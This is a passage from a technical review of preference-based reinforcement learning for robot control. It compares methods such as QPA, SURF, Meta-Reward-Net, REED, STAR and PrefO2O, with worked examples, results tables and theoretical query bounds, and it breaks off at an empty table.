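2. It draws all queries at random from that list. Since it doesn't measure disagreement, it needs only one reward network instead of three.
3. For each SAC update, it takes half of the batch from the recent trajectories and half from the whole replay buffer. Hu and colleagues call this hybrid experience replay.
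4. After the last query, it goes back to drawing the whole batch from the full buffer.

Hu and colleagues take clips from the last ten trajectories, which are already in the buffer but come from slightly older versions of the policy. They decided against running the current policy for extra episodes before each session, which would give clips that match it exactly, because this would require additional environment steps.

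Hybrid replay trains the critic much more heavily on recent experience. On the walking task, the teacher answers ten queries every 20,000 steps until the budget of 100 runs out, after about 200,000 steps. By then, the last ten episodes of 1,000 steps make up 5% of the buffer. Ordinary replay would take 5% of each batch from them, whereas hybrid replay takes 52.5%. This also addresses the concern that most of the updates to PEBBLE's critic use situations the policy no longer enters.

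Hu and colleagues used a scripted teacher to compare QPA with PEBBLE, which chose its queries by disagreement in these tests. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of five runs, in points for the locomotion tasks and success rates for the robot arm.

| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | QPA | SAC with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 803 ± 133 | 949 ± 22 |
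| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 653 ± 109 | 812 ± 60 |
| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 670 ± 302 | 925 ± 20 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 467 ± 32 | 503 ± 86 |
| Drawer Open | 3,000 | 58% ± 41 | 65% ± 43 | 92% ± 17 |
| Door Unlock | 2,000 | 74% ± 38 | 80% ± 38 | 100% ± 0 |

The evidence for QPA is good on locomotion but weak on manipulation. On the walker, QPA's lead is more than four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. On Drawer Open, the lead is 7 points with a standard error of about 27, so those runs don't show that QPA is better.

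Tests with other budgets show roughly how many queries QPA saves. On the walker, it scored 672 with 60 queries, more than PEBBLE's 571 with 150. On the quadruped running task, QPA scored 404 with 600 queries, while PEBBLE scored 410 with 1,000. QPA still needed its large budget on the humanoid, where its score fell from 467 with 10,000 queries to 79 with 5,000.

Part of this comes from changes other than the choice of queries. QPA also cuts every answered pair into 20 shorter training pairs, which PEBBLE does not do, and this usually helped. In an ablation, recent queries helped even without the other changes, but Hu and colleagues found it essential to combine them with hybrid replay. Performance fell when hybrid replay took no extra steps from the recent trajectories, but raising their share from 50% to 80% made little difference.

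QPA again learned faster than PEBBLE in a small check on the cheetah task, which used 100 answers from two of the paper's authors.

### Selecting by likelihood

The age of a clip is only a rough guide to its relevance. If a policy changes quickly, clips from ten episodes ago may already be out of date, and if it has hardly changed, much older clips would do as well. DUO therefore scores each stored trajectory $\tau$ by how likely the current policy would be to take the same actions:

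$$O(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log \pi(a_t|s_t)$$

The program subtracts the buffer's average score from each trajectory's score, divides by the standard deviation, and sets negative results to zero. It then draws trajectories with probabilities proportional to these results. If three trajectories have values of 1.5, 0.5 and −1 before negatives are set to zero, the program draws them with probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0. It never draws a trajectory that scores below the average, however old or new it is.

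The score measures whether the policy would act the same way in a given situation, but not whether the policy would reach that situation, because nobody knows the environment's transition probabilities. Suppose a walker has stopped falling over and so has learned nothing new about what to do on the ground. An old clip of it lying there and kicking could get a high score, since the current policy would still kick in the same way. Using only the last ten episodes avoids this problem, because the recent policy visited everything in them.

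In *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026) introduce PoLiCER, which also selects queries by their likelihood under the current policy. They warn that, without other changes, this selection makes the teacher's guidance too local, the model overfits to the early answers, and the critic begins to overestimate values.

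For example, the walker's first clips may show it swaying on the spot, and the teacher prefers those in which it leans forward. A reward network trained only on these answers may learn that more leaning is always better. The critic then predicts very high returns for leaning further, and the policy learns to do so. Later clips show the walker falling on its face. By then, both networks have trained on the early answers many times, and a few new answers may not correct what they learned.

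PoLiCER therefore resets the reward model and the associated critic selectively during training, depending on the critic's outputs, whereas Nikishin and colleagues reset part of their agents at regular intervals. Monitoring the critic's outputs is sensible because overestimation appears there directly. For instance, with rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, no return can exceed 100 (leaving out SAC's bonus for randomness), so a prediction of 130 must be wrong.

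A reset discards what the networks have learned, but the program can keep the teacher's answers and the replay buffer and train new networks on them without another query or environment step. The main drawbacks are the extra computing time and perhaps a temporary drop in performance.

Heo and colleagues report that PoLiCER consistently outperformed existing methods on a range of locomotion and manipulation tasks. This supports combining likelihood-based queries with resets, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from better queries, since resets can help an agent even when it learns from ordinary rewards.

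### Where the policy has been and where it goes next

The error bound for QPA applies to the current policy, but training changes that policy. SAC shifts it towards actions that the critic rates more highly, which the agent may never have tried. If the reward model is accurate only for states and actions the policy already visits, the next update is not guaranteed to improve the policy.

*Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* addresses the unreliability of reward models on trajectories unlike those in their training data. These errors do the most harm close to the current policy, because they misdirect its next updates. The paper's method, PPE, has the agent explore thinly sampled regions near the policy, then selects queries that mix familiar behaviour with behaviour from outside the existing data. In continuous control tasks,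 PPE used both preference labels and environment steps more efficiently than the methods it was compared with.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite on locomotion tasks, where QPA performed worse when they drew 20% or 50% of its queries from the whole replay buffer. They conclude that too much exploration in query selection wastes feedback, because high-reward clips appear in the buffer only by chance.

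The two results are compatible because the extra clips come from different sources. The whole buffer mostly contains what the agent used to do. Once a walker has learned to stride, asking about its early falls covers a wider range of behaviour, but the walker no longer behaves that way. PPE looks for behaviour that the policy could adopt soon, such as a slightly faster stride. The experiment with QPA is therefore good evidence against asking about past behaviour, but much weaker evidence against asking about behaviour that may come next.

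QPA still leaves some room for new behaviour. SAC keeps the agent's actions partly random, and whatever the agent tries is added to the recent trajectories that the teacher can judge. When Hu and colleagues removed SAC's bonus for randomness, performance got worse. A bonus like RUNE's could presumably serve the same purpose.

QPA asks only about recent behaviour in each session, but it also keeps training the reward model on the answers from all earlier sessions, so the training data covers behaviour from the policy's whole history. The reward model may still be wrong about behaviour the policy hasn't tried yet, and how much this matters depends on how soon the teacher can correct the mistake. With sessions every 20,000 steps, a walker that has learned to lean too far wastes at most 20,000 steps before the teacher sees it fall, but the teacher can't correct it after the query budget runs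 out.

One of QPA's results fits this account. On the Quadruped tasks, QPA sometimes did better early in training than SAC with the true reward, but its progress stalled after the last query. When Hu and colleagues raised the query budget and let the teacher answer throughout training, QPA often learned faster than SAC with the true reward, and on the Quadruped running task it also reached higher scores. The stall may have another cause, though, because QPA also stops using hybrid replay after the last query. Testing QPA with hybrid replay continued after that point would help separate the two explanations.

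With a fixed number of queries, it seems sensible to ask about recent behaviour while more sessions remain, and to use the last few queries on behaviour the policy is likely to reach afterwards. No experiment here tests that schedule directly.

A query can also compare recent behaviour with old behaviour. *DAPPER* (2025) pairs the current policy with one of its predecessors, favouring those whose behaviour is easy to tell apart from the current policy's. The teacher's answer then always concerns what the agent does now, and the two clips are unlikely to look the same. SENIOR favours clips with distinct directions of motion for a similar reason. However, in every round DAPPER initializes a policy and trains it until the reward converges before querying the teacher, so it probably uses more environment steps to save queries.

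### Several queries at once

Teachers usually answer queries in batches. The program chooses the whole batch before it receives any answers, so the batch may contain several nearly identical queries. For example, if a walker has just learned to crawl, the ten pairs with the highest disagreement could all compare crawling with standing.

Repeating a question can still be informative if the teacher's answers are noisy. In the example with pair A, the first answer provides 0.35 bits about which reward network is right. Asking about the same pair again provides another 0.22 bits, because it helps show whether the first answer was a fluke. But a scripted teacher without noise would give the same answer every time, so the repeat would add nothing. In either case, a different pair with the same disagreement could also have taught the reward model about something else.

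The risk is greater when all clips come from a short list. Hu and colleagues tried lists of 5, 10 and 50 trajectories. A list of 50 brought no improvement on the Quadruped running task, presumably because it included too much outdated behaviour. Very short lists didn't always help either, and the researchers suggest that pairs from such a list are more likely to resemble each other.

The number of queries per session also affects how much a selection rule can help. On the walker, a session of 10 queries shows the teacher 20 clips, or 1,000 of the 10,000 steps on the list. On Quadruped, a session has 100 queries, and their 200 clips contain as many steps as the entire list. Because the program picks clips at random, some overlap, and the teacher sees roughly 63% of the recent behaviour. That leaves little to select, so a better rule for ranking pairs can help only if the list is longer or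 the session has fewer queries.

DUO removes redundant queries with a clustering step. For every candidate pair, it calculates the difference in predicted reward between the two clips at each step. It then uses k-means clustering to group pairs with similar sequences of differences, and queries only the pair nearest the centre of each group. DUO sets the number of groups automatically, so it can adapt to how varied the candidates are. Feng and colleagues report that DUO outperformed earlier methods with the same or a smaller query budget, and that relevance, uncertainty and diversity each contributed.

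DUO's clustering depends on the reward model that the queries are supposed to improve. A hop and a stride look different to a person, but if the model gives them the same reward at every step, pairs containing them can end up in the same group. DUO would then drop a query that could have trained the model to distinguish the two movements.

Asking one question at a time would avoid redundancy, since each choice could take all previous answers into account. However, a replay-based method must refit the reward model and relabel the buffer after every session. Spreading 1,400 queries over a million steps in sessions of 100 requires about 7.5 million new reward labels. Asking them one by one would require about 700 million, and the teacher would have to be available every 714 steps. Smaller batches are therefore most attractive when answers are hard to get, as with an expert teacher, and computing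 power is plentiful.

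## Learning more from each answer

Ten answers about the walker cover 1,000 of the 20,000 environment steps between two sessions, and PEBBLE's reward model trains on no other steps from that period. The critic and the policy learn from the whole replay buffer, but their rewards come from a model trained on a small fraction of it.

Asking better questions changes which part of the agent's experience gets labeled, but not how much. Several later methods, most of them built on PEBBLE, give the reward model more to learn from. Some use the agent's own experience, which is already in the buffer. Others use demonstrations or answers about earlier tasks, which somebody has to provide first.

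### Labels without a teacher

Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, turned the reward model's confident predictions into extra training labels. At each session, their program draws random pairs of clips from the replay buffer, 10 times as many as the teacher labels (100 times if the total budget is below 1,000 queries). It predicts the teacher's answer to each pair with the Bradley-Terry formula. If the likelier answer has a probability above a threshold $\tau$, the program keeps the prediction as a pseudo-label $\hat y$. Otherwise it ignores the pair. The reward model then minimizes

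$$\mathcal L(\text{answered pair},\, y) + \lambda\,\mathbb 1[\hat P > \tau]\;\mathcal L(\text{unanswered pair},\, \hat y)$$

with $\lambda = 1$, and $\tau = 0.99$ on most tasks or 0.999 on three of them.

With a threshold of 0.99, an unanswered pair with predicted total rewards of 12 and 6 gives $\hat P = 1/(1+e^{-6}) \approx 0.998$, so the program accepts the label. If the totals are 12 and 9, $\hat P \approx 0.953$ and the program drops the pair. The cutoff is a gap of $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$. Over a 50-step clip, that is an average difference of only about 0.09 per step, on a scale from −1 to 1.

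A label the model has already predicted changes it only slightly, because the slope of the loss for the accepted pair is only about 0.002, compared with nearly 1 for an answer that contradicts the prediction. Much of SURF's benefit probably comes from its other technique, cropping.

The teacher compares clips of 60 steps. During training, the program cuts both clips to the same random length, between 45 and 55 steps, starting at a random point in each, and keeps the original answer. One answer yields 1,441 distinct pairs this way. These pairs overlap so much that they add far less information than 1,441 separate answers would, but they stop the reward model from relying on exactly where a clip begins and ends. The program chooses pseudo-labels using the full clips, then trains the reward model on the cropped ones. If the accepted pair has totals of 9 and 7 after cropping, the slope rises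 from 0.002 to 0.12, and training pushes the reward model to rank the cropped clips in the same order as the full ones. Cropping can also leave a pair with the wrong label, for example when the walker loses a comparison because it falls over in the last five steps of a clip and the crop removes the fall.

#### How a confident error survives

The teacher's first answers about a walker mostly compare falling with staying upright, so the reward model may learn to reward a high torso. Suppose it later predicts a total reward of 15 for a clip of the walker standing still and 9 for a clip of a low, crouching stride, though the teacher would prefer the stride. The gap of 6 is large enough for the program to accept the label "standing is better", and training on that label widens the gap.

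A single real answer about this pair would push the other way about 400 times as hard, because the slopes differ by a factor of $e^6$. The error is therefore easy to correct if the program queries this pair. But SURF chooses its queries by ensemble disagreement, which misses mistakes that all three networks share. Meanwhile, the policy learns to stand still and fills the buffer with more clips of standing.

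The ablations are consistent with this. Performance on the walker stayed good at thresholds from 0.97 to 0.999 but was worse at 0.95, which would have admitted the second pair above. It also dropped slightly when batches had the largest share of unlabelled pairs, which Park and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

#### Mixed results for SURF

With a scripted teacher and five runs per task, SURF beat PEBBLE on all six Meta-world tasks at equal budgets, and on four it matched SAC trained on the true reward. It needed 400 queries to match SAC on Window Open. Park and colleagues conclude that PEBBLE needs about six times as many, based on the 2,500 that Lee and colleagues had used. That figure was a budget from an earlier paper, not the smallest number that would have worked. On the walker, pseudo-labels and cropping each helped, combining them helped most, and the gain was largest with 50 or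 100 queries.

Other groups found less benefit from SURF. *Meta-Reward-Net* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) reports almost the same return for SURF as for PEBBLE on three locomotion tasks. In *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), SURF did worse than PEBBLE, averaging 43% of SAC's score against 53%. The evidence is stronger for cropping than for pseudo-labels, because cutting answered pairs into shorter ones also usually helped in QPA.

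### Testing the rewards through the critic

Meta-Reward-Net uses the same answers a second time, to test the critic. If the teacher preferred one clip, the critic's value for the first step of that clip should be higher. Its implied prediction is

$$P_Q[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp Q(s^1_0,a^1_0)}{\exp Q(s^1_0,a^1_0)+\exp Q(s^2_0,a^2_0)}$$

When this prediction is poor, the rewards that trained the critic may be at fault, so the program adjusts them:

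1. It copies the critic and gives the copy one update on a batch from the replay buffer, using the current reward model.
2. It checks how well the copy predicts the teacher's answers.
3. It calculates how a small change in each predicted reward would have changed that result, and adjusts the reward model in the direction that improves it.
4. It trains the real critic and the policy on the adjusted rewards.

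The program does this every 1,000 to 10,000 steps, depending on the task, and also fits the reward model to the answers in the usual way.

Suppose the critic values the first steps of two clips at 40 and 41, and the teacher preferred the first clip. The critic's values imply a probability of only 0.27 for that answer, so the loss falls at a rate of 0.73 per point added to the first value. If raising the reward of some stored step by one point would raise that value by 0.1 in the next update, the loss falls at a rate of $0.73 \times 0.1 = 0.073$ per point added to that reward. The stored step doesn't have to belong to either clip, so an answer can change the rewards of experience that the teacher never judged, if that experience affects the critic's values for the clips.

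A critic can fail this test even if its values are accurate. Liu and colleagues treat $Q$ as the expected return of the segment, but $Q$ also includes the return the current policy is expected to earn after the segment ends. At PEBBLE's discount factor of 0.99, about 60% of the weight falls after step 50, where the segment ends. The critic must also give the same value to the first steps of two segments that start with the same pose and action, even if the walker then trips in one and the teacher prefers the other. This is a good reason to keep the ordinary loss as well.

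Over ten runs per task, Meta-Reward-Net outperformed PEBBLE and SURF with budgets ranging from 100 queries (on the walker and Window Open, for example) to 10,000 (on Hammer). When Liu and colleagues tried 100, 400, 1,000 and 2,000 queries on the walker and Door Open, its lead shrank as the budget grew. This may be part of why Meta-Reward-Net scored barely above RUNE in the later comparison by Nabail and colleagues, which allowed 500 to 10,000 queries.

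The direct evidence that the critic becomes more accurate is weaker. Its mean squared error on the walker was 0.10, compared with 0.12 for PEBBLE and 0.07 for SAC with the true reward. On Door Open it was 0.48, compared with 0.52 and 0.45. Both differences from PEBBLE are about one and a half standard errors. Liu and colleagues also prove that the updates converge under certain smoothness conditions, but convergence doesn't guarantee a good reward. They acknowledge that the method still can't distinguish good actions from bad ones within a trajectory.

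*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) develops the two-level idea further. It also puts the reward model in an outer problem and the policy in an inner one. Its outer loss uses clips from the policy that the current reward produces, so the calculation can account for how changing the reward changes the behaviour the teacher will compare. The experiments used 500 scripted answers per run.

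### Learning the physics alongside the reward

REED, a method Metcalf and colleagues introduced in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), uses the unjudged experience without guessing any answers. It splits the reward network into an encoder, which turns an observation and an action into a list of features, and a single linear layer, which turns those features into a reward.

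Before each session, the program trains the encoder to predict the features of the next observation, rather than its raw sensor readings, from the current observation and action. This task needs no teacher, so every step the agent has taken since the last update can serve as training data. In the walker example, that means 20,000 steps instead of the 1,000 in the teacher's clips. The teacher's answers then train the reward using features that already reflect how the body moves.

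An encoder that has learned the results of actions helps the reward model generalize. For example, two different combinations of joint forces may both cause a stumble. If the encoder has learned that they lead to the same result, it gives them similar features, so an answer that lowers the predicted reward for one also lowers it for the other. A plain reward network would have to learn from the comparisons that the two are alike.

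REED learns to predict environment dynamics, and the replay buffer records what actually happened, so this training can't reinforce the model's own wrong preference predictions the way pseudo-labels can. However, the features that are easiest to predict aren't always the ones that matter to the teacher. The encoder could use its capacity to represent the regular swing of a limb that the teacher doesn't care about, and miss a small slip of the gripper that decides the comparison.

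A later study of REED, *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), compared it with PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net over ten runs. REED was consistently ahead on locomotion and among the best methods on manipulation, especially with little feedback. It also improved the on-policy method Preference PPO, and it kept its average advantage when the scripted teacher made various kinds of mistakes. This last result is encouraging because the main tests of SURF and Meta-Reward-Net used a teacher that is never wrong.

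### Limiting confidence

With few answers, a large reward network can fit all of them and still keep changing. Even when it already predicts an answer correctly, the loss has a slope of $1-\hat P$, which shrinks but never reaches zero, so every further training pass widens the gap between the two predicted totals. Christiano and colleagues' correction for random answers weakens this effect but doesn't limit how wide the gap can get.

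STAR sets one. Bai and colleagues replace the label of 1 for the preferred clip with $1-\varepsilon$, and the 0 for the other clip with $\varepsilon$. The loss is then lowest when the gap between the totals is

$$\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t) - \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t) = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the gap is 4.6. If it grows to 6, the slope changes sign and training brings the totals closer together. With a threshold of 0.99, SURF starts accepting pseudo-labels at the same gap of 4.6, so it widens the gaps that STAR would narrow.

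The limit introduces its own distortion. If a teacher prefers clip A to B, B to C, and A to C, the target gap for each pair is 4.6. Meeting the first two targets would put A and C 9.2 apart, so the reward model can't meet all three. Bai and colleagues found that a large $\varepsilon$ biases the rewards. The best value was larger for tasks with few answers than for tasks with many, so a new task may require some tuning.

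#### A second, more cautious critic

A reward error can grow once the critic learns from it, because the policy seeks out actions that the critic overrates, often ones the agent has never tried. STAR therefore trains a second critic, $\hat Q$, whose targets use only actions recorded in the replay buffer. It combines their values in a soft maximum:

$$\beta \log \mathbb E\big[\exp(\hat Q/\beta)\big]$$

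For recorded actions with values of 10, 12 and 14, this gives 13.0 at $\beta = 1$. It approaches the average of 12 for large $\beta$ and the maximum of 14 for small $\beta$. An untried action does not affect the result, even if the ordinary critic assigns it a value of 30. STAR then penalizes the policy for straying from actions with high $\hat Q$ values, much as offline methods keep a policy near its data.

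Bai and colleagues prove that, in a small finite environment, the cautious estimate converges to a value no higher than the optimal one, and that the two are equal when the data cover every situation and action. The proof takes the rewards as given, so a mistaken reward can still cause errors in both critics.

Their online tests covered three locomotion and three Meta-world tasks, with 100 to 4,000 scripted answers and five runs each. The table gives the scores Bai and colleagues report, as percentages of SAC's score with the true reward.

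| Method | Locomotion | Meta-world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 88% | 100% | 94% |
| Meta-Reward-Net | 78% | 61% | 70% |
| PEBBLE | 70% | 36% | 53% |
| SURF | 55% | 31% | 43% |

A method that scores 100% has matched SAC's performance but may not have solved the task, as the success rates in the ablation show. STAR also builds on TD3, a different off-policy algorithm, so some of its lead over the other methods could come from that choice. The ablation is more informative because it removes STAR's parts one at a time.

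| Task | STAR | Without the limit on gaps | Without the cautious critic | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run (return) | 713.5 | 609.2 | 579.7 | 491.5 |
| Window Open (success) | 65.0% | 50.0% | 41.2% | 10.0% |
| Sweep Into (success) | 81.2% | 59.7% | 51.4% | 41.6% |

In all three tasks, removing the cautious critic hurt performance more than removing the limit on gaps did. On Cheetah Run, value estimates were 32% too high with SURF, 25% with Meta-Reward-Net and 7% with STAR. Much of the apparent shortage of answers may therefore come from using the learned reward carelessly, and fixing that requires only computation. Bai and colleagues used human answers to teach four new movements, including a backflip and a high jump, with 50 queries each, but these were demonstrations without a baseline.

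### Starting from demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues combined comparisons with recordings of expert play on nine Atari games. Their agent first learns to imitate the expert and then improves with a reward model trained on comparisons. The recordings can also supply labels, because a program can assume that any clip of the expert beats a clip of the agent. This assumption stops being safe once the agent plays well.

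The agents outperformed pure imitation on seven of the nine games and reached superhuman scores on two, without access to the game's score. Comparisons thus let the agent surpass its demonstrator. Demonstrations help early in training, when the teacher would otherwise have only random behaviour to compare, and they matter most in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where random play achieves almost nothing.

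Demonstrating a game requires someone who can play it. An hour of expert play takes as much time as answering about 1,000 queries at the rate of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, and an expert's time may cost more than a contractor's. There may be no expert who can control a robot with an unfamiliar body.

### Starting from other tasks

Preferences often carry over between tasks. For example, people will usually prefer that a robot arm move directly to an object, whether it is about to open a door or press a button. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) first trains a reward model on answers from many earlier tasks. It uses meta-learning to find starting weights that need only a few updates on a new task's answers to produce a good reward model. This reduced the online feedback needed for Meta-world tasks by a factor of 20, and made it feasible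 to train policies for a real Franka Panda arm with answers from human users.

The factor of 20 doesn't count the answers collected on earlier tasks. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) says the method assumes roughly ten thousand labels spread over ten tasks, though elsewhere it gives the figure as thousands per task, which would be more. In the paper's experiments with only 100 labels on each source task and another 100 on the new task, the method performed poorly throughout, so the large stock of earlier answers seems to be essential.

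#### Transfer without new answers

PrefO2O uses no teacher queries on the new task. Before training on that task begins, people label 100 pairs of clips on each of two or three related tasks. One network encodes each clip as a vector $z$, and another encodes the difference $z_A - z_B$ between the vectors for clips A and B, which depends less on the task. The training objective also pulls the codes from different tasks towards the same average and spread. A reward model learns from the same labels.

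On the new task, the agent collects experience with PEBBLE, starting from this reward model. The program matches pairs of its new clips to labelled pairs from the earlier tasks by optimal transport, a method for pairing up two sets of points at the lowest total cost. The matched source pairs then vote on the label. Each pseudo-label gets a weight

$$w = \max_y \bar p(y)\cdot \exp\!\big(-D/\bar D\big)$$

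where $\bar p(y)$ is the share of the vote for answer $y$, $D$ measures how badly the earlier network reconstructs the new pair, and $\bar D$ is its average error on source pairs. If 60% of the vote favours the first clip and the error is twice the average, the weight is $0.6 \times e^{-2} \approx 0.08$. A unanimous vote with an average error gets 0.37. SURF measures confidence only by the reward model's own prediction, whereas PrefO2O also discounts pairs that look unlike anything people have labelled.

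(The matching has a possible flaw. It compares only the distances within each set, and swapping A and B in every pair would leave those distances almost unchanged if the network encodes both orders alike. In principle, the program could find an equally good match that reverses every label.)

The labels were accurate enough for PrefO2O to match or beat PEBBLE trained on scripted answers about the target task, and sometimes SAC trained on the true reward, across eight simulated tasks with five runs each. Wang and colleagues attribute this to PrefO2O's head start, since the other two methods learn from scratch. When the source tasks involved a different robot, performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. On a physical arm, PrefO2O stacked cubes in 7 of 10 trials and moved objects into a container in 6, compared with 2 and 1 for PEARL, an earlier method that matches raw trajectories.

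They also tested labels from a vision-language model, which need no teacher either, and found them less accurate. The model was GPT-4o, so a current one might do better.

Removing the learned encoding hurt performance most consistently. Without the pretrained reward model, the agent learned more slowly at first but caught up later in several tasks. When there was only one source task, results depended on which task it was. Wang and colleagues don't expect the method to work when the new task depends on a quality that no earlier task involved. For example, if people have only judged how directly an arm moves, the agent can't learn from their answers how gently to hold an egg.

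#### When the earlier answers pay off

Let $N_{\text{prior}}$ be the number of earlier labels, $n_{\text{scratch}}$ the answers a new task needs without them, and $n_{\text{new}}$ the answers it needs with them. The total is lower than starting from scratch each time once the number of new tasks $k$ satisfies

$$k > \frac{N_{\text{prior}}}{n_{\text{scratch}} - n_{\text{new}}}$$

The table uses 10,000 prior labels and a 20-fold saving for few-shot learning. For PrefO2O, it uses 300 prior labels and no new answers. It assumes the saving is the same for easy and hard tasks, which nobody has shown.

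| Answers needed from scratch | New tasks before few-shot learning is cheaper | New tasks before PrefO2O is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | 1 |
| 2,500 | 5 | 1 |
| 400 | 27 | 1 |
| 100 | 106 | 4 |

For a single task, then, few-shot learning moves the labeling to an earlier stage without reducing it. It does save human labeling for someone who teaches a robot many related skills, or who already has written reward functions for the earlier tasks and can use a program to produce the 10,000 labels. Better methods for learning from scratch make the saving smaller. Compared with PEBBLE, which needs 2,500 queries on Window Open, few-shot learning uses fewer labels in total by the fifth task, but compared with SURF, which needs 400, it takes 27 tasks.

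PrefO2O's 300 labels would take a person 15 to 25 minutes, so its saving in human time is much easier to believe. The total number of environment steps is less clear, because the labelled clips came from policies of varying quality on the source tasks, and those policies first had to be trained with a reward function or with other answers. The new task also still requires online training. On a physical robot, where a thousand answers are easier to get than a few hours of motion, it would make little sense to train several source policies just to avoid a few hundred questions, so the method would be worthwhile only if those policies already existed.

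## What theory says about interactions and queries

Nearly all the query counts so far come from experiments and hold for the tasks and settings tested. Theorists instead prove upper bounds on the environment steps and queries an algorithm can need in any environment of a given kind. To do so, they must study environments much simpler than a walking robot or make strong assumptions.

### Two kinds of guarantee

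The simplest proofs cover environments with $S$ states and $A$ actions, in which every episode lasts $H$ steps. Write $V^\pi$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns in an average episode, and $V^*$ for what the best policy earns. One kind of guarantee concerns only the final policy $\hat\pi$. After a stated number of steps and queries, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

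$$V^* - V^{\hat\pi} \le \epsilon$$

A regret bound limits the reward lost along the way. The agent runs two policies in each round, because the teacher needs two episodes to compare, so the total loss over $T$ rounds is

$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(2V^* - V^{\pi^0_t} - V^{\pi^1_t}\big)$$

If regret grows like $\sqrt T$, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, for example from 0.01 after 10,000 rounds to 0.001 after a million.

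An algorithm that performs poorly during training can still produce a good final policy. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) describes a variant of its method that chooses policies purely to learn from them. This variant can lose reward at a constant rate throughout training, yet its final policy is provably good. In a test on balancing a pole on a cart, it performed poorly during training but ended up competitive with an agent trained on the true reward.

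The number of queries usually grows with $1/\epsilon^2$. For PEPS, an algorithm by Xu and colleagues, one version of the bound is

$$N_{\text{queries}} = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{HS^2A}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

where $\tilde O$ means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. One of their test problems is a 4-by-4 grid that the agent crosses from corner to corner, moving right or down, so $S=16$, $A=2$ and $H=6$. The formula gives

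$$\frac{6\times 16^2\times 2}{0.1^2} = 307{,}200 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{6\times 16^2\times 2}{0.05^2} = 1{,}228{,}800$$

so halving $\epsilon$ quadruples the number of queries. The reason is noise in the answers. If a teacher prefers the better of two options 55% of the time, 400 answers bring the standard error down to 2.5 points, half the distance from a coin flip. If the options are closer and the figure is 52.5%, the same precision relative to the gap takes 1,600 answers.

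### From one count to two

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave what they believe is the first regret guarantee for the problem. Their algorithm, DPS, maintains two probability distributions, one over how the environment responds to actions and one over the reward of each state and action. Each round has four steps:

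1. Draw an environment and a reward function from these distributions, and compute the policy that would be best if the draw were correct.
2. Repeat this independently to get another policy.
3. Run each policy for one episode, and ask the teacher which episode was better.
4. Update both distributions.

Early on, the distributions are wide and the two policies tend to differ, so the agent explores. As the distributions narrow, both draws lead to the best policy more often. This approach is called posterior sampling.

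The reward update is a linear regression. For round $i$, let $x_i$ list how many more times the second episode visited each state-action pair than the first. Let $y_i$ be $\tfrac12$ if the teacher preferred the second episode and $-\tfrac12$ otherwise. The estimated rewards are

$$\hat r = M^{-1}\sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant of at least 1. DPS draws its reward functions from a normal distribution around $\hat r$, with a covariance proportional to $M^{-1}$. If both episodes visit the same state-action pairs equally often, $x_i$ is zero and the answer provides no information about rewards. The agent still pays for both episodes in regret, whereas with numeric rewards it would have learned from each of them.

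Novoseller and colleagues prove that the regret of DPS, averaged over the environments considered plausible at the start, approaches a rate of

$$S\sqrt{2AT\log A}$$

where $T$ here counts environment steps. This rate only applies in the limit, once the model of the environment has converged, and the theorem doesn't limit how long that takes. Xu and colleagues point out that the time could grow exponentially with $H$. DPS also asks a question after every pair of episodes, so it can't save queries separately. It was designed for settings where trying something costs as much as judging it.

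In small simulations with noisy answers, DPS was competitive with an algorithm that saw the numeric rewards. In one six-state environment with a small, easily found reward, most versions of DPS did better when the answers were slightly less reliable. With the most reliable answers, the agent had more trouble learning not to settle for the small reward.

Posterior sampling can also start from an offline preference dataset, as in a method Agnihotri and colleagues published in 2026. The formula for $M$ shows why this can help. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the dataset contains 99 comparisons in which the two episodes' visit counts differ only by one visit to the same state-action pair. That pair's entry in $M$ rises from 1 to 100, so its sampled reward starts with a tenth of the spread it would otherwise have. State-action pairs that the dataset doesn't cover remain as uncertain as before.

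#### Separate bounds for steps and queries

Xu and colleagues introduced PEPS with the first bounds that hold after a finite number of steps. Comparing policies by their episodes can favor the worse policy. If one policy earns a reward of 1 in 10% of episodes and nothing otherwise, while another always earns 0.01, the first is worth ten times as much on average, but a teacher who never makes mistakes prefers the second 90% of the time. Such a teacher's preferences between policies can even form a cycle. Xu and colleagues therefore assume that an episode from the better policy wins more than half the time, by a margin at least proportional to the difference in value.

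PEPS works backwards from the last step of the episode. For each state, it gives the agent an artificial reward of 1 for getting there, so the agent can learn to reach the state without the teacher. From that state, the agent tries one of two actions and then follows the best policy found so far for the remaining steps. The teacher compares two such attempts, and a standard algorithm for choosing between options using noisy comparisons selects which actions to try next.

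The guarantee has two versions. The table gives the value of each formula for the small grid at $\epsilon = 0.1$, again without constants and logarithms.

| Version | Bound on steps | Bound on queries | Steps on the grid | Queries on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
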